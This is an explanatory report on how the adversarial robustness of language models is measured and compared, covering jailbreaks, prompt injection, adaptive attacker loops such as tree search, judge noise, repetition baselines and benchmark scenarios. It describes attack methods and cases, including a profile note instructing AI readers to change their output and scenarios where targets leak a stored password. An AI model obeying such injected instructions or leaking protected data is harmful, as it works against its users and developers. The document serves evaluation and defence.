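# Comparing the robustness of AI models when attacks are random and adaptive

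## How adaptive attacks work and why their results vary

The adversarial robustness of an AI model is its ability to keep to its developer's limits and its user's instructions while somebody deliberately tries to make it do otherwise. Developers, government institutes and academic groups measure it by attacking the model, which is called red teaming, and usually report the result as a percentage. Buyers compare these percentages to see which of two models is harder to subvert, and developers compare them to see whether a new version improved on the old one. Comparison was fairly simple when testers replayed one list of attacks on every model. It is harder now that many testers use a second AI model as the attacker, which writes new attacks on every run and adapts them to the tested model's responses.

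### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and the vocabulary of a test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the user prompts the model directly to get around restrictions on its output. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) uses a harmless version, in which the forbidden output is the word "purple" and the attack succeeds if the model writes it.

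In a prompt injection, the instruction usually comes from a third party, who hides it in material that the model reads while working for someone else. Tom's Hardware describes a harmless real case in *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio*. A software developer who was tired of automated recruiting messages added a note to a LinkedIn profile telling any AI that read it to write in Old English and say "My Lord". One recruiter's message then opened with "My Lord Arthur" and continued in something close to Old English. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections by whose wishes the attack defeats. In a jailbreak, the user acts against the wishes of the model's designer, while in a prompt injection an outsider acts against the wishes of the user. The two terms overlap somewhat, because NIST also uses "direct" prompt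 injection for cases where the user injects the instruction.

The target is the model or system under attack, including its settings and safeguards, so the same model behind a filter is a different target. A goal is one thing the attacker tries to make the target do, such as answer one forbidden request. Agents are models that use tools like email on a user's behalf. Researchers who test agents often call the goal a scenario, which typically pairs a legitimate task with the attacker's task.

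An attempt is one attack that the attacker submits to the target and that a judge rules on once. The judge may be a person, another AI model or a simple rule, such as whether the reply contains the word "purple". Even this rule must specify how to treat capitals and line breaks, because the replies in the purple study include "PUrPlE" and a version of the word split over two lines. An attacker run is one complete execution of the attacker against one goal, started afresh and usually made up of many attempts.

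The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of goals on which the judge rules the attack successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name misleadingly suggests a share of attacks. Some reports do count attempts, which can give a very different figure. In a contest held by Nasr and colleagues, more than 500 people attacked AI agents, and together they succeeded in all 29 scenarios that were also tested with an automated attack. But fewer than one submission in ten succeeded in 23 of the 30 model-defence pairings for which the contest results give a rate per submission.

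### Fixed lists and adaptive attackers

A static attack set is a list of prewritten attacks that the tester replays on every target. It takes little effort to run, and every target faces the same attacks. Its weakness is that the attacks worked against some earlier model when they were published, and developers have had time to train against them since.

An adaptive attacker changes its attacks in response to the target's behaviour or design. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested static and adaptive attacks on two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, using 7,826 harmful requests. Six static disguises, including ciphers and role-play templates, succeeded in 0.17% of tries against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), an adaptive method in which an attacker model builds a tree of candidate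 prompts and discards the weak branches, succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5. These figures somewhat overstate TAP's advantage, because each static disguise counts as a separate try while a whole tree search counts as one. But even if every static success had fallen on a different request, the static attacks would have succeeded on only about 1% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Fable 5, so most of the gap would remain.

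People use "adaptive" in a weaker and a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, an attack only has to adjust to the target's replies, as TAP does, and can use the same program against every defence. Nasr and colleagues use the stronger sense, which requires an attacker who knows how the defence works, rebuilds the attack around it and has plenty of computing power. They take the idea from cryptography, where designers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows the system. By that standard, running TAP off the shelf with little computing power is not an adaptive attack. Using attackers who met the standard, Nasr and colleagues broke twelve published defences, most of whose designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

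### The loop inside the attacker

Most adaptive attacks repeat the same loop, which Nasr and colleagues divide into four steps. The attacker proposes candidate attacks, scores each one, selects the promising ones, and updates whatever it uses to produce the next batch.

Their own search attack on AI agents is an example. In each round, a language model proposes eight candidate texts. The program plants each text where the agent will read it, runs the agent and records what it wrote and did. A second language model, the critic, converts that record into comments and a score from 1 to 10. The program stores the candidates in a database that keeps the best one of each type, then shows the first model a mix of strong and randomly chosen candidates, with their scores, to use in the next round. The search depends on the graded score, because with only a yes or no from each trial, the program could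 not tell a near miss from a hopeless try, and the search would amount to random guessing.

The four main families of attack carry out the loop differently:

- Gradient attacks use the target's internal weights to calculate which small changes of text would make the wanted reply more probable, and then make those changes.
- Reinforcement-learning attacks train the attacker model itself, adjusting its weights after each batch so that high-scoring kinds of attack become more likely.
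- Search attacks leave the attacker's weights alone and improve a pool of candidate texts, by mutation and selection or by exploring a tree.
- Human attackers write an attempt, watch what the target does, keep what nearly worked and try again.

The score inside the loop guides the attacker's search, but the final verdict may come from a different judge, and the two can differ. In one reinforcement-learning run by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker model found that repeating a string many times made the target likely to echo it. This earned a high score but provided very little evidence about the defence.

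### Where chance enters

If a tester runs such an attacker twice on the same model, the two success rates will usually differ. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) describe ASR as a random variable, a quantity whose value depends on chance draws. These draws happen in at least four places.

Results depend first on the choice of goals. Testers select a few dozen or a few hundred of the harmful requests a person might make, and a different selection would have changed the success rate. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, note that commonly used sets hold 100 to 500 requests and that some papers cut them to as few as 40, often with little explanation of which ones they kept.

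Results also vary because of the attacker. A language model that writes attacks picks its words partly at random, and a random seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices, determines which words it picks. One lucky phrasing early on can change the rest of the search. *Divide and Inject* (2026) isolates this effect by repeating its searches with three seeds on the same 81 pairs of task and attack objective, so differences between the repeats can't come from new goals. Training an attacker adds more variation, because a second training run would have produced a different attacker. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) has one training run per condition, so a difference between conditions could come from the conditions themselves or from chance in the training runs.

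The target's replies are also partly random. Chatbots normally sample each next word from a range of likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how widely they sample. Many testers set it to zero to get the same reply every time, but replies can still vary. Monteuuis and colleagues put harmless questions to two Claude models ten times each at temperature zero and got varying answers, far more often from one model than from the other. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) attributes most of the variation between its temperature-zero scans to the providers' services. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) repeats a set of simulated cons three times and attributes all the variation to the attacker's choices in conversation. That is right only if the target always gives the same reply to the same conversation, which is a strong assumption given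 the results above.

The last source of variation is the judge, which decides whether each reply is harmful. Monteuuis and colleagues imagine ten replies, seven plainly harmful and three borderline, and a judge that calls each borderline reply harmful half the time. With the same attack and the same replies, the judge can give an ASR of 100% on one pass and 70% on the next. Each of these extremes has a one in eight chance of occurring. Judges also make mistakes that aren't random, and a judge may err in the same direction every time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI judges do only slightly better than chance, on average, when they rate replies from tests of this kind.

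Differences in set-up can change an attack's results in ways that look like chance. Beyer and colleagues ran one gradient attack on one model under several reasonable configurations, varying details such as the template that wraps the user's message and the model's numerical precision, and got success rates from 71% to 85%. Repeating an attack with different random seeds averages out the effect of the seed, but not the effect of the template.

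### Why a robustness score is not a benchmark score

An ordinary benchmark gives every model the same questions, so the questions cannot explain why one model scored higher, and with enough of them luck evens out. In an adaptive test, the attacker writes each new attack after seeing the model's last response, so two models may share a list of goals but face different attacks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that a benchmark samples from a declared distribution, whereas open-ended red teaming changes the distribution as it finds new attacks. Red teaming is good at discovering failures, but its success rate does not estimate how common they are unless the tester also specifies the process for generating attacks.

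Attempts within a run are not independent evidence. The attacker bases its tenth attempt on the first nine, so if the early ones take a poor approach, the later ones may repeat it. Most attackers also stop at the first success, so they make fewer attempts on easy goals than on hard ones. A tester therefore learns much less about a model from sixty attempts on one goal than from one attempt on each of sixty goals.

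The score also depends on both the attacker and the target. Franco later added a newer model, Fable 5.1, after switching to a more recent attacker model. Fable 5.1 appeared less robust than Fable 5, at 8.2% against 2.7% on the two attack methods used on both. Franco calls this a comparison of "(target, attacker) pairs" and gives reasons to think that the new attacker does not explain the whole difference. One is that attacks on child-safety requests became less successful under tree search, which is unlikely to result from a stronger attacker alone. This seems a fair argument that Fable 5.1 is less robust, but a weaker one for how much less. Rerunning Fable 5 against the newer attacker would settle the matter, but Franco had not done so.

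Reusing old attacks on a new target does not solve this, because those attacks were tuned on something else. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) restarts the attack loop for every combination of task, target and prompt format, using three attacker models with six seeds each, for 18 runs per combination. This is meant to put every combination under similar pressure.

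*EvalSafetyGap* lists six things a tester has to state before a rate means much: what counts as harmful, what access the attacker has, how many attempts it gets and when it stops, how the judge treats partial answers and refusals, how often the target refuses innocent requests, and the exact version and settings of the target. Two honest laboratories can part ways on any of these. Suppose they test the same model on the same 100 goals, with a judge that never errs. On 50 goals the model never gives way. On 30 a single attempt works one time in twenty, and on the remaining 20 it works half the time. The first laboratory makes one attempt per goal and should expect

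30 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.5 = 11.5 successes,

so it reports about 12%. The second allows 20 attempts per goal and counts the goal as lost if any of them works. Nearly all of the 20 weak goals fall. If attempts are independent, each of the 30 harder ones falls with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64, and the expected total comes to 39%. An attacker that learned from its failures might well push that higher.

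One laboratory estimated how often a single attempt succeeds and the other estimated how often an attacker who keeps trying succeeds, so their results differ without either having made a mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same mismatch in a published comparison of two attacks, where one method had 392 responses per goal in which to succeed and the other had one. Even with the same goals and settings, repeating either test would typically give a result two or three percentage points from its expected figure.

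## Deciding which success rate to compare

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons of attack success rate (ASR) often compare two different quantities, like a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Enrolling more patients would not make that trial valid. The mismatch is harder to spot with ASR because both numbers have the same name and many papers don't explain how they computed theirs.

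### What a success rate estimates

An observed ASR describes one particular set of attacks. "Model A is safer than model B" is a claim about attacks that nobody has run yet, so the observed rate matters only as an estimate of some true quantity, which statisticians call the estimand. For a jailbreak test, Chouldechova and colleagues define the estimand through a threat model with three parts, written M = (s, D, C):

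- s is the success criterion. It equals 1 if the target's response really is the undesirable behaviour and 0 if it isn't.
- D is the goal distribution, meaning the whole population of harmful requests that the tester cares about and how much each one counts.
- C is the set of conditions, such as what the attacker knows, what it may change and how much it may spend.

The tester must also choose an aggregation rule, which turns the results of several attempts on one goal into a single result. With one attempt per goal, the estimand is

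α = Pr[ s(L(τ(P)); P) = 1 ], with P drawn from D,

where L is the target and τ(P) is the prompt that the attack builds from goal P under conditions C. In words, α is the probability that one attack on a randomly drawn goal makes the target do what the tester counts as harm. Nobody can observe s or D directly, so the tester substitutes a judge J for s and a list of n goals for D, and computes

ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(L(τ(Pᵢ)); Pᵢ).

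Two ASRs can be compared if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that comparing their estimands would make sense even if the tester knew both exactly. The second is measurement validity, which means that each ASR accurately measures its own estimand. More data cannot make up for a lack of coherence, just as measuring a two-year survival rate more precisely does not make it comparable to a five-year rate.

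A precise definition of undesirable behaviour isn't enough either. A tester could define it as any response containing the word "hibiscus", which is clear but has nothing to do with safety. An identical procedure doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If a developer trains a new version of a model on the test questions, the same test no longer measures the same thing in both versions. Two different procedures can still be comparable, as when a tester uses separate English and French materials to apply one definition of toxic speech in Canada. Similarly, two models tested with adaptive attackers will never face the same prompts, but the comparison can still be fair if the estimand is the same.

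### The main quantities and the questions they answer

Suppose two invented models face the same attacker on the same 100 goals. Model A gives way to 5% of attempts on every goal. Model B gives way to 90% of attempts on ten goals and never gives way on the other ninety. If attempts are independent, the expected results are:

| Quantity | Question it answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
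| Mean success per attempt | How often does a single attack work? | 5% | 9% |
| ASR@20 | On what share of goals does an attacker with 20 attempts succeed at least once? | 64% | 10% |
| Success on all of 5 repeats | On what share of goals does the attack work every time? | almost 0% | 6% |
| Attempts needed to succeed on half the goals | How much effort does broad success take? | 14 per goal | no number is enough |

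Model A looks safer by mean success per attempt and by success on all repeats, while Model B looks safer by ASR@20 and by the effort needed. All four results are correct, so testers have to choose between them based on the threat they have in mind. Mean success per attempt suits an attacker who gets one chance, such as by planting an instruction in a document that an agent will read once. ASR@k suits an attacker who can keep trying, with k set to the number of attempts they could make before somebody blocked the account. *EvalSafetyGap* advises testers to fix the number of attempts before the evaluation, since otherwise they can pick whichever number makes the results look best.

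Requiring success on every repeat is useful when the concern is instead that somebody will publish a prompt that works reliably for anyone who copies it. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, count a jailbreak as successful only if all k evaluations return a harmful verdict. Going from one evaluation to ten lowered ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points across eleven experimental configurations. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so it came from inconsistent verdicts by the judge, not from unreliable attacks. A tester who wants to know whether a prompt works reliably should draw a fresh reply from the target each time and keep the judge as consistent as possible.

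The number of attempts needed is most useful when ASR is close to 100%. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran three attacks on two models, using 159 harmful requests. Against Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, two of the attacks reached 98% and 99% after 1,000 attempts per request, but one had needed 484 attempts to reach 95% and the other 320. Some testers may prefer to report the average number of attempts before the first success, but they must then decide how to treat goals on which the attack never succeeds. If they leave those goals out, model B in the table has an average of about 1.1 attempts and model A an average of 20, even though the attack never succeeds against model B on ninety goals.

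#### One attacker, the average attacker or the strongest

All of these quantities depend on which attacker the tester used. One of the attacks that Feng and colleagues tried was ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write suffixes that weaken a target's refusals. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 75% of requests against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and 100% against Llama-3.1-8B, according to one of their two judges. This apparent difference in safety almost disappears when each model faces whichever of the three attacks works best against it, because both rates are then essentially 100%. ADV-LLM had trained against an earlier Llama model, which probably explains much of the original gap.

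An older study, *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), shows the same problem with averages. It tested 17 attacks on eight models. The average ASR over attacks was 0.36 for Llama 2 and 0.60 for GPT-4, which makes Llama 2 look considerably safer. The strongest attack on each model had an ASR of 0.88 against Llama 2 and 0.80 against GPT-4, which makes GPT-4 look slightly safer. Five of the attacks require access to a model's internals or its full sampling settings, so the study could not run them on GPT-4. The reversal remains when only the twelve attacks run on both models are compared, because the averages are then 0.29 for Llama 2 and 0.60 for GPT-4, and the strongest attacks are the same as before.

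The averages differ so much partly because several attacks disguise the request in a code or a rare language, which GPT-4 could read and Llama 2 mostly couldn't. A request translated into Zulu succeeded 76% of the time against GPT-4 and 8% against Llama 2. An average over attacks depends on how many of each type the tester included, and it can make a model look robust because it failed to understand the request. I would not put much weight on the 0.08 difference between the strongest attacks, given the spread between repeated measurements, but Llama 2 clearly no longer has a large advantage on this comparison.

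"Strongest" also has two meanings. If two attacks each succeed on 40 of 100 goals, with no goal in common, the best single attack has an ASR of 40%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on 80%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers use the label "Top-1" for both calculations. Both figures tend to rise as the tester adds attacks, so a model tested with twenty attacks will tend to look weaker than one tested with five.

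#### The rise over a model's own baseline

Some testers, including the industry benchmarking consortium MLCommons, report how much an attack adds to the failures that occur without one. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first as written and then inside known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, and they call the 7.57-point difference the Resilience Gap.

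A developer can use this gap to see how much damage jailbreaks do to existing safeguards, but it is a poor guide to which model is safer overall. A model whose unsafe responses rise from 25% to 30% has a smaller gap than one that goes from 2% to 12%, though it fails far more often in both conditions. Three of the eight models had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including real robustness, failure to understand the altered request, and training to refuse anything that resembles a jailbreak. It is best to report the gap alongside the two rates used to calculate it.

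### Generation Exploitation and GCG

The mismatch in reply counts that Chouldechova and colleagues found comes from a study of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, a model Meta released in 2023. Generation Exploitation, which got 392 replies per request, leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the target samples its words. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which got one reply per request, is a gradient attack that tunes a string of characters added to the end of the request. The original study reported an ASR of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective.

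The 392 replies comprised eight from each of 49 sampling configurations. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and the judge assessed only that one. The resulting ASR roughly estimates how often at least one of 392 replies is harmful. For GCG, the testers ran 500 optimisation steps on each request and used the final string to generate a single reply.

A gap between these two rates is almost inevitable. If a single reply to some request is harmful only 1% of the time, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 independent draws is about 98%. The figure of 0.89 may be valid for what it measures, but it doesn't show that Generation Exploitation beats GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would count any success among 392 of the 500 strings GCG produces along the way. They do not report running it, so their analysis does not establish which attack is stronger.

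They tested whether the sampling settings mattered as much as the original study claimed. For each of 100 harmful requests, they sampled 49 replies under every configuration. The success rate of a single reply stayed near 0.2 for most configurations and changed only at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose steadily with temperature.

This can happen because very different patterns can produce the same average. If two requests in ten always succeed and the other eight never do, a single attempt succeeds 20% of the time on average, and 49 attempts still succeed on only 20% of requests. If all ten requests instead succeed 20% of the time, the single-attempt rate is the same, but 49 attempts will succeed on practically every request. Raising the temperature moved Llama 2 partway from the first pattern towards the second. Many requests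 became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance to a small one, which is enough when the attacker has 49 tries. On the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, the single-reply rate also rose noticeably with temperature.

In a more recent experiment, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found that the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna, another small open model, reversed when the number of attempts changed. DeepInception, which wraps a request in layers of fiction, scored 32% with one reply per request. An attack that keeps rewording the request scored 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When DeepInception got five replies and the rewording attack got only one search of five rounds, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewording fell to 16%. The change also reduced the rewording attack's starting points, so the number of attempts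 cannot explain the whole reversal. Each version was run only once, though chance seems unlikely to account for an 82-point swing in the gap between the attacks.

### How well does plain repetition do?

If a test counts an attack as successful when any one of many attempts works, the attack should at least beat the plain request repeated the same number of times. Many studies instead compare it with the plain request sent once. For example, Chu and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat once each, and 31% succeeded. Their best attack, a random search over suffixes, succeeded on 88%.

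Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to the same model, repeating each one unchanged 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. The model gave at least one harmful reply to 83% of the requests, according to their judge. Most of the 17 published jailbreaks had scored below 60% on this model. The comparison with 0.88 is only rough because they used a different judge from the original study. They warn against comparing the two figures directly, though they expect the judges to mostly agree.

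The choice of judge may make more difference than that. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each, at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. The success rate was 100% when they counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase, 80% with a trained classifier, and 50% with a newer language model that checked whether the reply was specific and convincing. An informal reading by hand gave about 42%. The trained classifier comes from the Generation Exploitation study, which also supplied the judge behind the 83% figure. A stricter judge might therefore have given a figure well below 83%, especially as very high temperatures tend to produce garbled text that a lenient judge can mistake for an answer.

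Despite this, there is still a case for a repetition baseline. When Nguyen and colleagues sent each of their 50 requests to Llama 2 once, none succeeded according to any of the three judges. Repetition alone raised the rate to about 42%, even by the lowest estimate. Llama 2 is an old model, so these figures are little guide to how often a current one would comply. But it is a mistake to compare k attempts at an attack with a single plain request, whatever the model's age. Anyone who reports success within k attempts for a new attack should also report it for k repeats of the plain request.

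### Requests that break no rule

Another weakness of the 83% figure, shared by the study that supplied the requests, is that models answered many of the requests without any attack. Llama 2 answered 31% of them on the first try, and Vicuna answered 52%. Either these models had very poor safeguards or many of the requests were not harmful.

Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found many that no reasonable policy would forbid, such as a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. They checked the ten requests labelled "Political Activities" against the version of OpenAI's usage policy that probably applied at the time. Answering would clearly break the policy in one case, might break it in seven and would clearly not break it in two. Many of the requests begin with "Can you" and ask whether the model is able to do a task, without giving enough detail for the model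 to do it. A reply such as "yes, tell me more about your campaign" hardly shows that the model has been subverted. Chu and colleagues had concluded that attacks on OpenAI's models did especially well in this category despite an explicit ban, but the requests don't support that conclusion.

One warning sign in the original results is that plain requests in the "Adult Content" category succeeded 83% of the time on average, while attacks succeeded only 61% of the time. Five other categories show the same pattern. The drop is hard to explain if the model normally refuses these requests. A more likely explanation is that the model readily answers them and the attacks garble the question.

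Invalid goals can also change which model looks safer. Suppose 30 of 100 goals are harmless, and attacks succeed on 7 of the 70 harmful goals against one model and 14 against another. If both models answer all the harmless requests, the reported rates are 37% and 44%, a small difference even though attacks on harmful goals succeed twice as often against the second model. If the second model instead refuses half of the harmless requests, its rate falls to 29%, and being less helpful makes it look safer than the first.

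Similar problems affect other collections. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used set, are for the same thing, so one weakness can count 24 times. Another set includes a request to diagnose cancer from "these symptoms" without listing any. Souly and colleagues required each of the 313 requests in their own set to be distinct, answerable by a moderately capable model, and detailed enough for a person to grade the reply. They also kept only requests that the latest models from several major developers refused.

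That last rule removes harmless requests quite effectively, but it can make comparisons unfair. The models used for screening start with a failure rate of about zero by construction, while a model from another developer may not. I think it is safer to have people check each request against a written policy, and to use the models' refusals only to decide which requests need a second look. Testers can then publish the success rate of the plain requests for every model so that readers can see whether anything is badly wrong.

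Valid goals alone do not make success rates comparable across categories of harm. A model may have a higher ASR for fraud than for hate speech because the fraud requests are easier. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. Comparing categories becomes meaningful if the requests in each reflect what people ask a deployed system, but the results then describe the rate of harm in typical use rather than absolute weakness.

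### Finding a failure without measuring a rate

Much red teaming doesn't need any of this, because it aims to find out whether a failure can happen at all. Chouldechova and colleagues call this an existence proof. If a developer says that an agent will never forward private email to a stranger, one reproducible case refutes the claim, however the tester chose the goal and however many attempts came before. The case also gives the developer something to fix. It therefore makes sense to let attackers follow their curiosity, change methods halfway through and concentrate on whatever looks weakest, even though all of these would spoil a measurement.

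Comparing models by the number of failures a red team finds can be misleading. If the team finds three failures in one model and ten in another, the second model may be weaker, or the team may have spent longer on it or learned from the first. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret without a record of how much effort went into it. A team that wants both to discover failures and to compare models can explore freely first, then fix the goals, budget and success criterion and run a separate test on each model.

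## Giving each model an equally strong attacker

Whichever success rate a tester compares, the result depends on how hard the attacker tries and how well its methods suit each model. Testers often deal with this by giving every model "the same attacker", but that phrase can describe at least four different tests, which can rank the same models differently.

### What "the same attacker" can mean

The simplest comparison replays a static attack set, which favours any model that the attacks were not developed against. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured this advantage using 62 successful attack sequences that AI attackers had developed against three models (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). They replayed each sequence three times on each model. The sequences succeeded in 67% of replays on the model they came from and in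 12% on the other two.

The result of the comparison can depend on which model the attack sequences were developed against. Sequences developed against GPT-5.4 made the two models look about equally weak, working in 25 of 36 replays on GPT-5.4 and 26 of 36 on Gemini. Sequences developed against Gemini made GPT-5.4 look far more robust, working in 84 of 114 replays on Gemini but only 6 of 114 on GPT-5.4.

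A tester can instead run the same algorithm on every target, with the same instructions and limits, and let it write new attacks each time. No target then has the advantage of facing attacks written for a different model, but the algorithm may still suit one target better than another. When Jain and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the attacker, it succeeded in 7 of 105 runs against Gemini and 7 of 105 against another copy of GPT-5.4. When Gemini was the attacker, it succeeded in 24 runs against Gemini and 7 against GPT-5.4. In one scenario, the target decides whether to accept a conference paper, and the attacker slips false claims of authority into the author's reply to reviewers. Each attacker had 20 follow-up runs against Gemini in this scenario. GPT-5.4 never succeeded, Opus succeeded 11 times and Gemini 15 times. Testing only with GPT-5.4 would have missed this weakness. One possible reason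 for such gaps is that attacker models refuse to write some kinds of attack.

The program around the attacker model matters too. Jain and colleagues ran a competition in which every team had to use the same small open model, but the average success rates of the teams' attackers still differed by 23 percentage points.

Another option is to tune the algorithm separately to each target. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) did this for 15 open-weight models, using a bandit algorithm, which tries different options and gradually shifts towards those that succeed. The algorithm chose from the same 70 known jailbreaks for every model, but could settle on different ones for each. On well-defended models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss family, this raised ASR by around 40% over the jailbreaks that were strongest on average across models.

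Tuning uses queries, and the tester should count them and keep the number equal across targets. Trying 100 jailbreaks on each of 1,000 practice requests would take 100,000 queries, while the bandit algorithm needs only a few per request. Shukla and colleagues also tuned on one set of requests and measured success on another, so the attacker could not gain by memorising what worked on the test requests.

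Tailoring an attacker to its target does not always make it stronger. Jain and colleagues tested targets that remembered earlier rounds, using an attacker whose instructions wrongly assumed that the target started fresh each round. The attacker succeeded in 17 of 54 runs. With instructions rewritten to account for the target's memory, it succeeded in only 8 of 54. Some of that drop may be luck, but it is a reason to check that a tailored attacker beats the generic one before relying on it.

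The last option is to compare each model under the strongest attacker that anyone has found for it. This comes closest to what a determined adversary would do. But as mentioned earlier, models tested with more attacks tend to look weaker, partly because the highest of several noisy success rates tends to overestimate the true rate. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence and kept each defence's original benchmark, so they warn that their figures do not necessarily allow comparisons between defences.

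Much of the gain from pooling several attackers can come from the extra runs. Jain and colleagues report that three attacker models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful texts as the best one alone, with three times as many runs. Every successful run produced a different text, so the pooled totals of 25, 30 and 53 for the three targets are the sums of the separate totals. If the best single attacker had kept up its success rate over the same number of runs, it would have found about 45, 48 and 72. The number of scenarios that at least one attacker broke is a better measure of what variety adds. After pooling, this number stayed at 7 for Opus, rose from 8 to 9 for GPT-5.4, and rose from 9 to 12 for Gemini.

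For most comparisons between models, a sensible default is to use the same attack algorithm with an equal tuning budget for each target, and to repeat the test with at least two attacker models. If the ranking changes with the attacker model, it depends partly on the choice of attacker, and the tester should not conclude that any one target is the most robust.

### The gap in capability between attacker and target

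An attacker model of fixed ability is not equally strong relative to every target. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) estimates how much this matters, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It defines the capability gap as

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score),

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), a transformation that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. For each target, it then fits a straight line that predicts the logit of ASR from the gap. Take an attacker that scores 80%. Against a target that scores 60%, the gap is about +0.98, and against a target that scores 85% it is about −0.35. The same attacker is therefore well ahead of one target and slightly behind the other, and the line predicts a lower success rate when the attacker is behind.

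Whether to correct for this depends on the purpose of the test. Real attackers can use the best available tool against any model, so a buyer who wants to know which product is harder to subvert should keep the attacker fixed. A developer who wants to know whether one model had better safety training might prefer to compare success rates at an equal gap, because a fixed attacker gives the more capable model an advantage that has little to do with its safeguards.

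Capability doesn't seem to explain much of the difference in robustness between commercial models, though. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared models' scores on a science test with the success of human-written attacks from a public competition, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The two findings are compatible. The scaling study fits a separate line for each target, so it mostly describes what happens when the attacker improves, while the institute compared models whose developers had put very different amounts of work into safeguards. But the institute's result casts some doubt on the scaling study's prediction that human attackers will succeed less often as models become more capable.

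### What further rounds add

Jain and colleagues presented their benchmark at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026. Its 21 scenarios give the target a routine job, such as answering support tickets, while the attacker controls some of the text that the target reads. In each round, the attacker submits one text and a program checks the target's reply for a specific violation. The attacker sees the reply and the verdict before it writes again, but the target has no memory of earlier rounds. A run ends at the first success or after 15 rounds. The researchers ran each of the nine pairings of attacker and target five times per scenario, for a total of 945 runs.

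| Rounds counted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A tester who counted only the first round would have concluded that all three models were almost invulnerable. Success was still rising when the runs stopped, so the 15-round figures are not an upper limit. These figures are revised from the conference abstract, in which Jain and colleagues gave a range of 8.3% to 19.0% for 15 rounds.

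Opus ranks as less robust than GPT-5.4 at round 10 and more robust at round 15, but this is weak evidence of a real reversal. Out of 315 runs against each model, attacks succeeded against Opus two more times than against GPT-5.4 at round 10 and five fewer times at round 15. Under a broader check for forbidden text in the replies, Opus again ranks as less robust, with 48 successful attacks compared with 34 for GPT-5.4.

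The models' totals are nearly equal, but their results also differ widely within individual scenarios. In one, the target's context includes a password from a previous user's session. Opus leaked it in 30 of 60 follow-up runs, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini. In the conference-paper scenario, attacks succeeded in 26 of 60 runs against Gemini, one against GPT-5.4 and none against Opus. The overall ranking therefore depends partly on how many scenarios of each kind the benchmark includes.

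The first-round figures may understate what an attacker with a single chance could do. Jain and colleagues calculated them by cutting off runs that were planned for 15 rounds, and an attacker with 15 rounds can use the first to probe. A separate test in which the attacker is told it has only one attempt would better measure the risk from a single attempt.

Much of the gain from extra rounds comes from learning from earlier attempts rather than from repetition. On three scenarios, Jain and colleagues compared an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies with one that could not, giving each 15 attempts per run. The attacker with the history succeeded in 13 of 36 runs and the other in none. Two of the 13 successes are doubtful because the target approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but removing them still leaves 11. The two attackers were therefore not equally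 strong, even though they had the same number of attempts.

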